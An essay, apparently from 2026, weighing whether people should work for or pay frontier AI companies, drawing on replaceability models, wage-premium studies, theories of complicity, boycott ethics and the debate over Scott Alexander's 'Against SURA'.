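Some people might take a harmful job to do it badly. MacAskill praises Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have. Glover considers a weapons scientist who does just enough work to avoid being fired, and warns that a person who lies at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. Few AI researchers could hide deliberately poor work for years from colleagues who read their code.

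The calculation should also include the value of what the person does instead. In the example where refusing makes things worse by 0.8 units, refusing becomes the better choice if the alternative work does more than 0.8 units of good that wouldn't have happened otherwise. An engineer who beats an equally able candidate to a job at a safety nonprofit therefore adds little. If she would have donated part of her OpenAI salary, as MacAskill suggests, the good those donations would have done counts against refusing.

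The formula can also show when refusing is a mistake. Suppose a safety researcher would do 5 units of good at a company and her replacement would do 4. Then h is −5 and r is −4. If f is 0.5, her refusal results in 3 fewer units of good, so it is a mistake unless she does more good than that elsewhere. Much of the disagreement between Rogero and the people who take safety jobs is about whether h is positive or negative.

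### A junior engineer and a senior researcher

Replaceability is a much better excuse for some people than for others. The table uses invented numbers to compare a junior engineer with a rare senior researcher, who does a hundred times as much harm in this example.

| Who refuses | h | r | f | Harm averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior engineer, with a slightly weaker replacement | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
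| Senior researcher, with a much weaker replacement | 1,000 | 600 | 0.5 | 700 |
| Senior researcher, with a more harmful replacement | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 400 |

By refusing, the junior engineer averts about a fifth of the harm she would have done. If her employer has a fixed number of junior openings and plenty of good applicants, that share may be even lower. 80,000 Hours said in 2023 that people starting out at AI companies probably wouldn't have much impact, "whether for good or for bad", and that what they learned would usually matter more. So a junior engineer's decision should depend mostly on what else she could do and how each job would change her. If she has a good alternative, she gives up little by refusing.

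For the senior researcher, refusing averts a lot of harm even if her replacement is more harmful. With f at 0.5, refusing would backfire only if the replacement did more than twice as much harm as she would have. But the advantage disappears if she does the same work for a rival.

### Scarcity, pay and automation

The best evidence that senior researchers are hard to replace is what companies pay them. Curi reported in October 2026 that the best researchers were "in extraordinarily short supply", and that companies competing for them in 2025 offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers also got favourable terms for receiving their shares and a lot of freedom to criticise the industry in public. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their top researchers.

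A company that pays $200 million for one researcher presumably thinks the next candidate is worth far less to it. That is evidence of a large gap between h and r for capabilities researchers, but it is weaker evidence about f. Companies also pay these sums to take people from each other, and a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta helps Meta but hurts OpenAI. Scarcity doesn't protect everyone, either. OpenAI fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

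AI that does research could weaken this leverage. In the supply and demand model, f counts jobs, but harm depends on whether the work gets done. Suppose a researcher who would do 10 units of harm refuses, and the company hires nobody because its models can do 80% of her work. The job has disappeared, so f looks like 1, but 8 units of harm still happen. It is more accurate to count the models as a replacement that is certain to start, with r at 8 and f at zero, so her refusal averts only 2 units.

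Automation may at first make a few people more important. If models write most of the code and run most of the experiments, progress may depend more on the researchers who decide what to try and can tell when a result is wrong. Junior engineers would then lose leverage before senior ones.

The evidence so far fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. Top researchers were still scarce in October, even though models already write a large share of Anthropic's code. Sales jobs make up a growing proportion of the companies' vacancies, which might mean that they need fewer engineers, but companies with fast-growing revenue would hire more salespeople anyway. A better test would compare how much research slows when people of similar seniority leave, before and after their teams start relying on AI.

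### Do people demand more pay for work they think is immoral?

If enough people avoid a job on moral grounds, the employer has to pay more to fill it. MacAskill says that controversial careers often pay better because fewer people want them. This is in tension with his claim that someone else will take the job anyway. Higher pay may attract a replacement, but the added expense may lead the company to hire fewer people.

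Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether the premium exists. Using Swiss labour market data, they found that industries people rate as immoral pay more, even after accounting for many differences between workers, jobs and industries. Because unmeasured differences could still explain the gap, they also ran two laboratory experiments in which participants named the lowest pay they would accept for a task. One version of the task involved making a dishonest statement and reducing a donation to a good cause, while another was almost the same but without the dishonesty or harm. Pay was consistently higher for the immoral version.

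In these experiments, people who had shown less concern about acting immorally in a separate test were more likely to end up in the immoral job. This supports the worry that a replacement will be less careful. But in the second experiment, workers in the immoral job could give up some of their pay to reduce the harm it caused, and they did so more often than workers in a beneficial job gave up pay to increase its benefits. The researchers hadn't expected this and don't have a firm explanation. One possibility is that people in the immoral job earned more and could better afford it.

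In that second experiment the number of jobs was fixed, so f was zero. Refusing couldn't reduce the number of people doing the immoral work, while accepting gave a person the chance to make it less harmful. Someone who cared only about consequences should have wanted the job, but people with stronger moral concerns still tended to avoid it. Schneider and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted not to be involved. That may be a good reason to refuse, but it means that an AI worker's strong feeling about refusing isn't evidence that refusing will reduce harm.

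Other experiments had similar results. *How malleable is the aversion to stigmatized work?* (Schneider, Schonger and Schurtenberger, 2025) found that people wanted substantially more money for a job that helped market tobacco than for a similar job without the stigma. Reading arguments from the tobacco industry or its opponents made no difference. Columbia Business School describes a field experiment by Vanessa Burbano in which online workers asked for 44% less pay for the same position after learning about the employer's social responsibility.

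None of these studies measured what AI workers would demand. Opinions about AI companies are probably less settled than opinions about tobacco, so arguments may sway them more. The very high pay of top AI researchers isn't good evidence of a moral premium, because their rare skills are enough to explain it.

### Can one customer make a difference?

Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT can also say that one cancellation changes nothing. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) answers a similar excuse about buying chicken. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases make no difference, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is raised and killed. The same is true for any batch size T, because each purchase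 then has a 1 in T chance of adding T birds.

Whether one customer's purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have after 66 sales. If they buy exactly 50, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by buying nothing. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew the total would be 67 would have no reason of this kind to refrain, but customers don't normally know the total. Similarly, if OpenAI cut its spending by $1 million a month for every 50,000 subscribers it lost, each person who cancelled would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a cut, so the expected cut would be $20 a month.

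Mark Budolfson, another philosopher, objects that customers often know enough to rule this out. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. The man would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000, so a customer who knows this can buy a shirt and be almost certain that he won't print any more as a result. Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Shops and wholesalers always have some unsold stock, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so one customer's choice almost certainly doesn't change how many cattle ranchers raise.

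Budolfson is right that the chance of crossing a threshold isn't always 1 in T, but spare stock alone doesn't bring the expected effect close to zero. A butcher who always keeps five extra chickens still has to order more as he sells them. The T-shirt printer is different because he prints the same number at every normal level of sales. So the expected effect of boycotting an AI company depends largely on how closely its plans follow its revenue.

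If a subscriber who pays OpenAI directly cancels, the company's revenue falls by $20 a month, because there is no shop or wholesaler in between. It is less clear whether this changes what the company does. In the short run, frontier companies resemble the T-shirt printer because they have long-term computing commitments and investors' money. Over several years, though, their revenue affects how much investors will give them and how much computing power they can afford, so Kagan's argument becomes more plausible.

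Some harms grow gradually, without thresholds. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice a single missing bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. If revenue gradually speeds up dangerous research, a subscriber's contribution is also real but tiny. How she uses the money she saves by cancelling could easily matter more, just as a junior engineer's alternative work can.

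Other customers may also take the place of one who cancels. Cancelling frees up computing power, which a company that is short of it can use to serve someone else or to do research. In the supply and demand model, one customer's withdrawal reduces sales by a fraction s/(s + d) of what that customer bought, where s and d now measure how strongly the supply of the AI service and the demand for it respond to price. If the company can't quickly add capacity, s is close to zero, so sales barely fall. Replacing customers is harder when the company has spare capacity, or when customers leave faster than it can find new ones.

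## Can taking part be wrong even if refusing changes nothing?

Being replaceable is a good excuse for taking a harmful job only if all that matters is what changes as a result. Many people think that what the person does also matters. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, defended this idea with a story about a chemist called George.

George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research more zealously. He is offering George the job partly because the rival alarms him.

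A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce, would tell George to accept the job and would think the answer obvious. Williams thought the answer was wrong. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he lets his rival do as for what he does himself. Williams called this negative responsibility, and it means George has to work on weapons because someone else is keen to. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to drop a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's projects mean that dropping it would produce the best outcome. He called this an attack on the man's integrity, by which he meant the connection between his convictions and his actions.

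Utilitarians often answer that people who refuse in such cases are being squeamish. Williams replied that utilitarians who say this are assuming what they need to prove. They treat George's horror as one more unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's interests, but he feels it because he thinks the work is wrong. He may be mistaken, but calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is.

Integrity doesn't always outweigh the consequences. In another of Williams's stories, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, but that this wasn't obvious. He gave no formula for distinguishing this case from George's, but Jim would certainly save nineteen lives, while George would at best slow some research down. The more confident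 someone is that taking a job at an AI company would prevent a catastrophe, the closer their case is to Jim's.

Williams's argument from integrity also applies to any commitment, whether or not it is a good one. An engineer who has built her life around creating superintelligence could use it against anyone who asked her to stop. So the argument explains why George needn't give up his objection just because a rival would take the job, but it can't show that the objection is correct.

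Halberstadt (2026) uses the older chemist's argument in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, saying that if a worried person turns down an alignment job at a frontier company, someone equally skilled who doesn't care about extinction will take it. But an alignment researcher's position differs from George's, because she would be doing work she believes in for an employer she fears, while he would be doing research he opposes. So she needs to know whether working for that employer makes her responsible for what the rest of the company does.

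### Two accounts of complicity

Most people assume that we are responsible for a harm only if we made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. The philosopher Christopher Kutz points out that, on this view, no one is responsible when a large enough group does something terrible. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes Kutz's example of the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen in 1,000 planes killed some 35,000 people, though historians now think the number was nearer 25,000. Just as many people would have died with 999 planes, so no individual airman made a difference.

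Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. People take part intentionally when they mean to do their share of something the group is doing together. This doesn't make each airman guilty of thousands of killings. Levine thinks nobody should accuse the airmen of homicide, but that something would be morally wrong with an airman who didn't care what happened because his plane hadn't affected the total. Each airman owes regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace afterwards, while someone who spent that night at home in Iowa owes none of this.

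Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees. Slim's (2013) review of *On Complicity and Compromise* recounts the incident that prompted their work. A young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer made her complicit in any rape he later committed.

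Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility. People whose involvement could have had no effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past, aren't complicit. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves, which in simpler letters is:

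Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is how bad the wrong is. C is the size of the person's contribution, including how essential it was, how close it was to the harm and whether the person could undo it. R is the person's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong. S is how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery, but R is zero, so he deserves no blame.

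Being easy to replace lowers C. Suppose R and B are both 1, C is 0.4 and S is 0.5, so blame is 0.9. If being replaceable cuts C to 0.1, blame falls by a third, to 0.6. If the person didn't share the wrongdoer's purpose at all, S would be 0, and the same change would cut blame from 0.4 to 0.1. So being replaceable does much more to excuse an employee who dislikes what the company is doing than one who wants it to succeed. C needn't fall to zero, because Lepora and Goodin count contributions that would have mattered if things had gone differently, so a back-up assassin who never fires is still an accomplice.

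The formula is less exact than it looks and works better as a checklist. Shared purpose has no unit of measurement, and the second term leaves out how bad the wrong is, so sharing a shoplifter's aims would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's.

### A researcher, a colleague in safety, a cook and a customer

On either account, a person can be complicit only if someone else is doing wrong. Suppose that a frontier AI company does wrong by racing to build AI that it may not be able to control.

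A capabilities researcher at the company is deeply involved. Unlike the crews over Dresden, she doesn't want to hurt anyone. But she does intend to do her share of building the next model, and building it is what the company does wrong. Kutz's principle therefore covers her even if a colleague could take over her work tomorrow. Lepora and Goodin might well call her a co-principal. In Reagle's examples, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm that other people later misuse is only a contributor, but consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. The capabilities researcher resembles the consultants because she has adopted the company's plan and works on it directly. She probably has other offers, so she can't plead coercion.

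Kutz's principle gives a less certain answer about a safety researcher, because the answer depends on what she thinks she is part of. If she sees herself as helping her company build superintelligence safely, she has joined the same project as the capabilities researcher. If she would shut the project down if she could and is there only to limit the damage, she arguably takes no part in the wrong. Levine raises a similar puzzle about a journalist who travels with a military unit that kills a civilian. But intentions are hard to check, even one's own, and a few years at a company may change them.

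On Lepora and Goodin's account, the safety researcher is complicit in both cases if her work improves the product or her presence helps the company recruit. But they also think complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", so her complicity doesn't mean she should quit. Their answer seems more useful than Kutz's because it depends on the effects of her work, which other people can at least try to find out.

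A cook in the company canteen has also chosen to work there. Levine thinks that someone who buys shares in a negligent company is morally connected to the deaths it causes, even if he had no reason to know about the negligence, and a cook is at least as closely connected as a shareholder. But a cook who means only to make lunch isn't trying to do his share of building AI. He scores close to zero on every item on Lepora and Goodin's checklist. He had no part in the planning, his contribution is remote, and he may know little about the risks and badly need the wages. Refusing would also achieve little, since almost nobody at the company is easier to replace.

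A person who pays for ChatGPT doesn't join OpenAI's project, so Kutz's principle probably doesn't apply to her. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen the principle to people who take part knowingly. That might include a subscriber who knows that her $20 a month helps pay for more powerful models. By Lepora and Goodin's standards, her contribution is tiny and far removed from any harm, and she can stop next month. A business that spends $10 million a year on the same models contributes more than 40,000 times as much money and has correspondingly more to justify.

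### Is it wrong to build something that might kill everyone?

Some people think taking part can be wrong whatever rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that anyone helping to build the AI in question needs "a damn good reason" to carry on. He says he isn't a deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong regardless of their results, but that helping to build it looks like such an act.

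In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to work out whether a rule of this kind forbids supporting the least irresponsible AI company. He mentions a Twitter poll that asked people whether they would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be slightly better off, but most people would recoil from the job.

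Alexander began with the familiar test of acting only in ways that would be good if everyone acted that way. This rules out assassinating bad leaders, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. He then tried a rule against being the first to break a norm that most people keep. That lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let him spread misinformation on his blog, since others already do. He settled on the compromise that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others have already broken the norm in a way that guarantees that anyone who still keeps it will lose.

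He thinks that rule allows people to support an AI company, because tens of thousands of people already work for one and nobody is refusing on the understanding that others will refuse too. He admits that the same reasoning would allow someone to become the slightly gentler guard, which suggests that he was looking for the wrong kind of rule. His versions protect arrangements that people keep for each other's benefit, such as a truce. But a camp guard wrongs the prisoners, and they have a claim against him whatever the other guards do. If the people AI endangers have a similar claim against each company that endangers them, the behaviour of its rivals can't cancel that claim.

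Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, rejects "we are the good guys" as a reason to race, because in most conflicts both sides sincerely believe this about themselves. Alexander answered that he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army either. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, instead compares joining the race to citizens arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government before drug cartels can, while promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace plainly thinks the government should arrest both groups. The cartel analogy captures the danger to bystanders better than the Ukrainian one, since Ukraine's soldiers mainly endanger an invading army, while a superintelligence that escapes control would kill people who had no part in the race. But it fits AI less well in that no government can arrest every AI developer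 in the world.

#### How likely does the harm have to be?

No sensible rule against killing forbids every act that might kill someone. *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, points out that people drive cars and use products that expose others to harm, and few think this breaks the rule.

Even a tiny probability of extinction is serious, though. There are about 8 billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. At 10%, the low end of Amodei's range for AI destroying humanity, the figure is 800 million. That range covers AI from every developer, so Anthropic's share is smaller, but it would have to be 1/100,000 of the total to bring the figure down to 8,000. For people who accept such estimates, the exact threshold hardly matters.

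The threshold matters more for one employee. An engineer who raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion adds eight expected deaths, which is more than enough to meet it. But if a replacement would raise the chance just as much, she adds nothing, and a rule that judges each person by the risk they add would excuse her and, for the same reason, each of her colleagues. To condemn what they do together, the rule has to apply to taking part in the project, as Kutz's principle does.

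The rule also needs to specify whose estimate of the danger counts. The reply to Alexander argues that it binds only people who believe the harm is likely. Otherwise, critics would be accusing people of breaking a moral rule when they only disagree with them about the facts. A commenter objected that short rules such as "thou shalt not kill" help a community coordinate because they leave little room for private judgement. The answer was that people already read that commandment as a ban on murder, which requires intent.

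This is right about sincere disagreement, but a rule that depends only on beliefs excuses people who avoid thinking about the risk. In 2023 a commenter on an effective altruism forum described meeting a developer at Anthropic who worked on capabilities and put the chance of doom at 50%, but didn't seem to have given much thought to safety when asked about it. That developer breaks the rule on any reading. Someone who has deliberately avoided forming an estimate deserves little credit for doing so, and Lepora and Goodin's account also covers people who should have known.

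#### Consent

Consent can make it acceptable to expose people to risks that it would be wrong to force on them. Test pilots and volunteers in drug trials agree to the risks they take. Jim's captives beg him to accept the captain's offer, which is a large part of why shooting one of them seems defensible. Drivers haven't explicitly consented to the risks of traffic, but they impose similar risks on each other, share the benefits and can vote to change the traffic laws.

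Nobody has asked the 8 billion people whom a superintelligence would endanger whether they accept the risk. Some might, such as a patient dying of a disease that AI could cure, but a company can't accept it on behalf of everyone else. Permission from the US government would help a little, since Americans elect it, but that government can't consent for people in Kenya or Brazil. The lack of consent doesn't determine an exact threshold, but it is a good reason to set the threshold far below the risks people choose for themselves.

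#### Trying to make it safer

Many employees of AI developers would say they work there to reduce the danger. *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gregory Mellema, distinguishes between excuses and justifications, and this defence could be either. An excuse removes the blame for a wrong act, as a gunman's threat does for a bank teller who hands over the money, while a justification shows that the act was the right one. Someone still deciding whether to take a job needs a justification.

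Good motives aren't enough to justify taking part. Lepora and Goodin think that people who contribute to a wrong to prevent a greater one should admit that they are contributing, instead of claiming that pure intentions make it harmless. A safety researcher is justified if she can reasonably expect her work to remove more danger than it adds, and she has to keep checking whether that is still true.

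It also matters how she reduces the danger. A guard who beats prisoners 10% less is still beating them, but a doctor who treats them is doing something else, even if her presence helps the camp run more smoothly. Capabilities researchers who say they work for the more careful company are like the guard, while safety researchers whose work really concerns safety are more like the doctor. So the rule counts heavily against capabilities work and much less against safety work. Even for capabilities work, it is more plausible as a strong presumption than as an absolute ban. Jim's case suggests that enough certainty about saving lives can override almost any rule, but few people who build AI can be as certain as Jim that they are doing so.

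### May customers and workers force a company to change?

A company's wrongdoing doesn't by itself give customers the right to punish it or force it to stop. Waheed Hussain raised this problem in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). Vigilantes enforce their own idea of justice without a court's authority or safeguards. Hussain worried that consumers who use their buying power to change society do something similar, because they bypass the democratic process in which citizens settle such disputes as equals. Buying power is unequal, so a firm that cancels 1,000 subscriptions has much more influence than a student who cancels one.

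Hussain accepted some campaigns of this kind. Roughly, he thought they should respect basic liberties, appeal to a reasonable idea of the common good, deal with matters the legislature hasn't already settled, and treat pressure on companies as a step towards legislation rather than a substitute for it. A boycott calling for a pause in AI development until there are laws to make it safe would do well by these standards. A boycott over Greg Brockman's donations to MAGA Inc. would do worse, because giving money to a political cause is a lawful way to take part in politics. Its supporters could reply that a $25 million donation buys far more influence than one vote.

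Christian Barry and Kate MacDonald replied in *Ethical Consumerism: A Defense of Market Vigilantism* (2018) that consumers may use their market power for moral ends in more cases than Hussain's conditions allow. Legislatures can be slow, and they often neglect people outside their borders, whom AI endangers too. It would also be strange if a customer could leave OpenAI because Claude writes better code but needed a democratic mandate to leave because she thought OpenAI was dangerous.

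Barry and MacDonald seem right about ordinary customers, since a company isn't entitled to anyone's $20 a month. Hussain's worry is stronger when a few people have a lot of power. If fifty irreplaceable researchers threatened to leave unless their company adopted their policy on military contracts, they would be deciding a public question without having been elected to do so. But the company's executives, who would otherwise decide it alone, weren't elected either.

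Linda Radzik, in *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* (2017), considers whether a boycott can be a form of punishment, in which ordinary people deliberately make a wrongdoer worse off. If it is, boycotters have some of a punisher's duties. They need good evidence, a proportionate penalty and the right target. Resist and Unsubscribe gets the target wrong when it treats Brockman's donations as OpenAI's. If a boycott badly hurt OpenAI, the cook might also lose his job before any executive did. And a fair punishment ends, so organisers should say what the company would have to do to win its customers back. Someone who cancels only to keep her own money out of AI development has fewer of these duties, because she isn't trying to punish anyone.

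### Blaming the people who take the jobs

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks employees deserve blame as well. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told people at frontier companies who care about protecting the world to quit, and said that anyone who stays is probably "just a henchman for a supervillain megaproject". A commenter asked what would happen if the safety-minded staff all left and less careful people replaced them. Elmore expected almost nothing to change at the companies, because she thinks those staff have no influence there. Her main complaint is that people who work at the companies, have friends there or hope for a job there stop saying in public that AI is dangerous.

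So Elmore thinks quitting does change the movement outside the companies. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of her critics, called her advice overstated and probably harmful if people followed it literally. He thought the pressure to keep quiet was worse for people who want jobs in AI policy, and that working at a company can give someone a better platform to speak from. But he wanted employees to hear the "henchman" view, since it might help them notice things they would otherwise miss.

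Eevee (2023), a member of the effective altruism movement, wrote *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* after overhearing someone at a party tease a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation. Eevee had no objection to criticism of organisations, but asked people not to criticise individuals' career choices unless someone asked for feedback. Eevee argued that outsiders rarely know why a person took a job, and that unsolicited advice tends to annoy people. Eevee also argued that people trying in good faith should be kind to each other, because nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work. After objections, Eevee explained that the plea covered only people who do safety work.

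Most of the replies disagreed. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, said he knew of no career as harmful as cutting-edge capabilities research, and that a person's standing in the movement should depend partly on their career. He didn't want to exempt everyone in a "safety" job, because companies can label commercial work as safety. Another commenter said he would tell a friend not to drive drunk even if the friend hadn't asked for feedback.

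A commenter called levin made the best argument against staying silent. Eevee wanted people to cooperate with anyone acting in good faith, but levin replied that one way to test someone's good faith is to tell them politely that their work seems harmful and listen to the answer. A person who has thought about it will usually have a reply. A rule against questioning individuals, levin added, would have protected people at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its founder misused customers' money.

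Eevee is right that outsiders often know too little to condemn someone, but that is a reason to ask questions. Criticism should also be proportionate to complicity, so a capabilities researcher who expects a catastrophe deserves much more of it than a safety researcher, and the cook deserves almost none. A comment on *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AI industry* usefully distinguishes telling a researcher that her work is evil from telling her that she is evil. Calling her evil makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually, and may leave her with nobody outside the company to talk to when she starts to have doubts.

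## If careful people refuse, does AI fall to careless ones?

One engineer who turns down a job at Anthropic barely changes who builds AI. But if everyone who fears extinction turned such jobs down, the people who don't fear it would build AI without them. Scott Alexander raised this objection in *Against SURA* in autumn 2026. His main critics share his fear that AI could kill everyone but disagree with him about whether refusing to build it makes that more or less likely.

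Alexander coined the term SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that stopping is the only ethical course, whatever rivals do. In the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, companies that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem, must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees who share that conviction should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment and however their employer compares with its rivals. Countries that share it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on. Alexander complains that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

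### Alexander's argument

Alexander sorts the alternatives into two plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development. In an earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he makes fun of opponents who keep hearing "unilateral" when supporters mean that the United States and China would both slow the training of new models, while people went on using the existing ones. Plan C covers everything else, but mainly it means that safety-minded companies keep a lead and spend it on safety. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, breaks it into steps:

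1. Alignment-pilled companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as they can.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander's case against SURA then goes roughly like this:

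1. Plan A would be best, and people should try to bring it about.
2. It probably won't happen.
3. So much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C.
4. When careful people and companies stop unilaterally, they badly damage Plan C.
5. Stopping unilaterally doesn't make Plan A likely enough to compensate, and may even make it less likely.
6. So careful people should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and shouldn't stop unilaterally.

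Mowshowitz rejects Alexander's conclusion but agrees that Plan A is the best option and will probably fail, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. That alone doesn't show that refusing is a mistake, because public resignations could be worth some damage to the fallback if they made a pause much more likely.

### A model of the trade-off

Let p be the chance of a global pause if nobody refuses, and let A and C be the chances of a good outcome under Plan A and Plan C. Without refusals, the overall chance of a good outcome is pA + (1 − p)C. Now suppose that refusals raise the chance of a pause by x but lower the chance that Plan C succeeds by y. The overall chance becomes (p + x)A + (1 − p − x)(C − y). Subtracting the first from the second gives:

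Net effect of refusing = x(A − C) − (1 − p − x)y

The first part is the gain from moving some probability from Plan C to Plan A. The second is the damage to Plan C, which matters only if no pause happens.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose A is 0.9, C is 0.5, p is 0.1 and x is 0.05. The gain from refusing is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If y is 0.02, the loss is 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.017, so refusing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 54% to 54.3%. If y is 0.05, the loss is 0.0425, so refusing lowers the chance to 51.75%. The gain and loss cancel when y is about 0.024. Two people who agree on all the other numbers could therefore disagree about refusing if one thinks it would lower Plan C's chance of a good outcome by two percentage points and the other thinks five.

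### Do departures damage Plan C?

Alexander thinks the two plans need different things. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to check that countries keep their promises. Plan C needs companies whose staff and leaders take alignment seriously, and SURA tells those people to leave.

Mowshowitz accepts that if everyone followed SURA, Plan C would suffer, but he doesn't think we can infer much from this about the next few people who leave. He isn't certain, but he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C as well as Plan A. If he is right, y in the model would be negative, and refusing would help whether or not a pause happened.

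Managers who have just lost a respected researcher may spend more on safety to keep the others. A public resignation may also lead to laws that bind careless companies as well as careful ones. Alexander's argument concerns departures from careful companies, so it gives a capabilities researcher at a careless one, such as xAI, no reason to stay. If she leaves and doesn't join another careless company, the careful companies' lead grows a little. Plan C and SURA also advise her to leave.

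There is some evidence that refusals can improve companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible.

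Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. But if Amodei is right, turning down a job and explaining why is an effective way to change a company, and it should work on Anthropic too. A candidate who turned down Anthropic because its safety policy was too weak could push it to improve, which would strengthen Plan C.

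Alexander's argument is much stronger for safety researchers at the most careful companies. They would make the AI safe during the pause in Plan C, and a lead is of little use without them. Anthropic employs many of them, so it could probably lose one without much harm to the plan. If fifty left together, the damage could be serious and would be hard to undo in the few months the plan allows.

### How long is the lead?

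Plan C gives researchers only as much extra time as the careful companies' lead. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the top US companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use when it matters.

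Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. One month is a twelfth of the lower figure. If all the US companies paused together and used up their whole lead over China, they would gain six months to a year, so at best they would just reach that figure. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

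A short lead both helps and hurts Alexander's case. A careful company that stopped would quickly lose its place at the front, so y could be large. But a short lead also makes Plan C weaker than it sounds, so there is less to lose by damaging it. If a careful company is only three weeks ahead, protecting its lead is a poor reason for a worried capabilities researcher to stay.

Racing to stay ahead may also leave everyone with less time. Amodei says a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point because it suggests that Anthropic could keep some of its good influence while racing less hard.

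Plan C could make a good outcome more likely even if Anthropic lost its lead. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still credits it with some advantages. Commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

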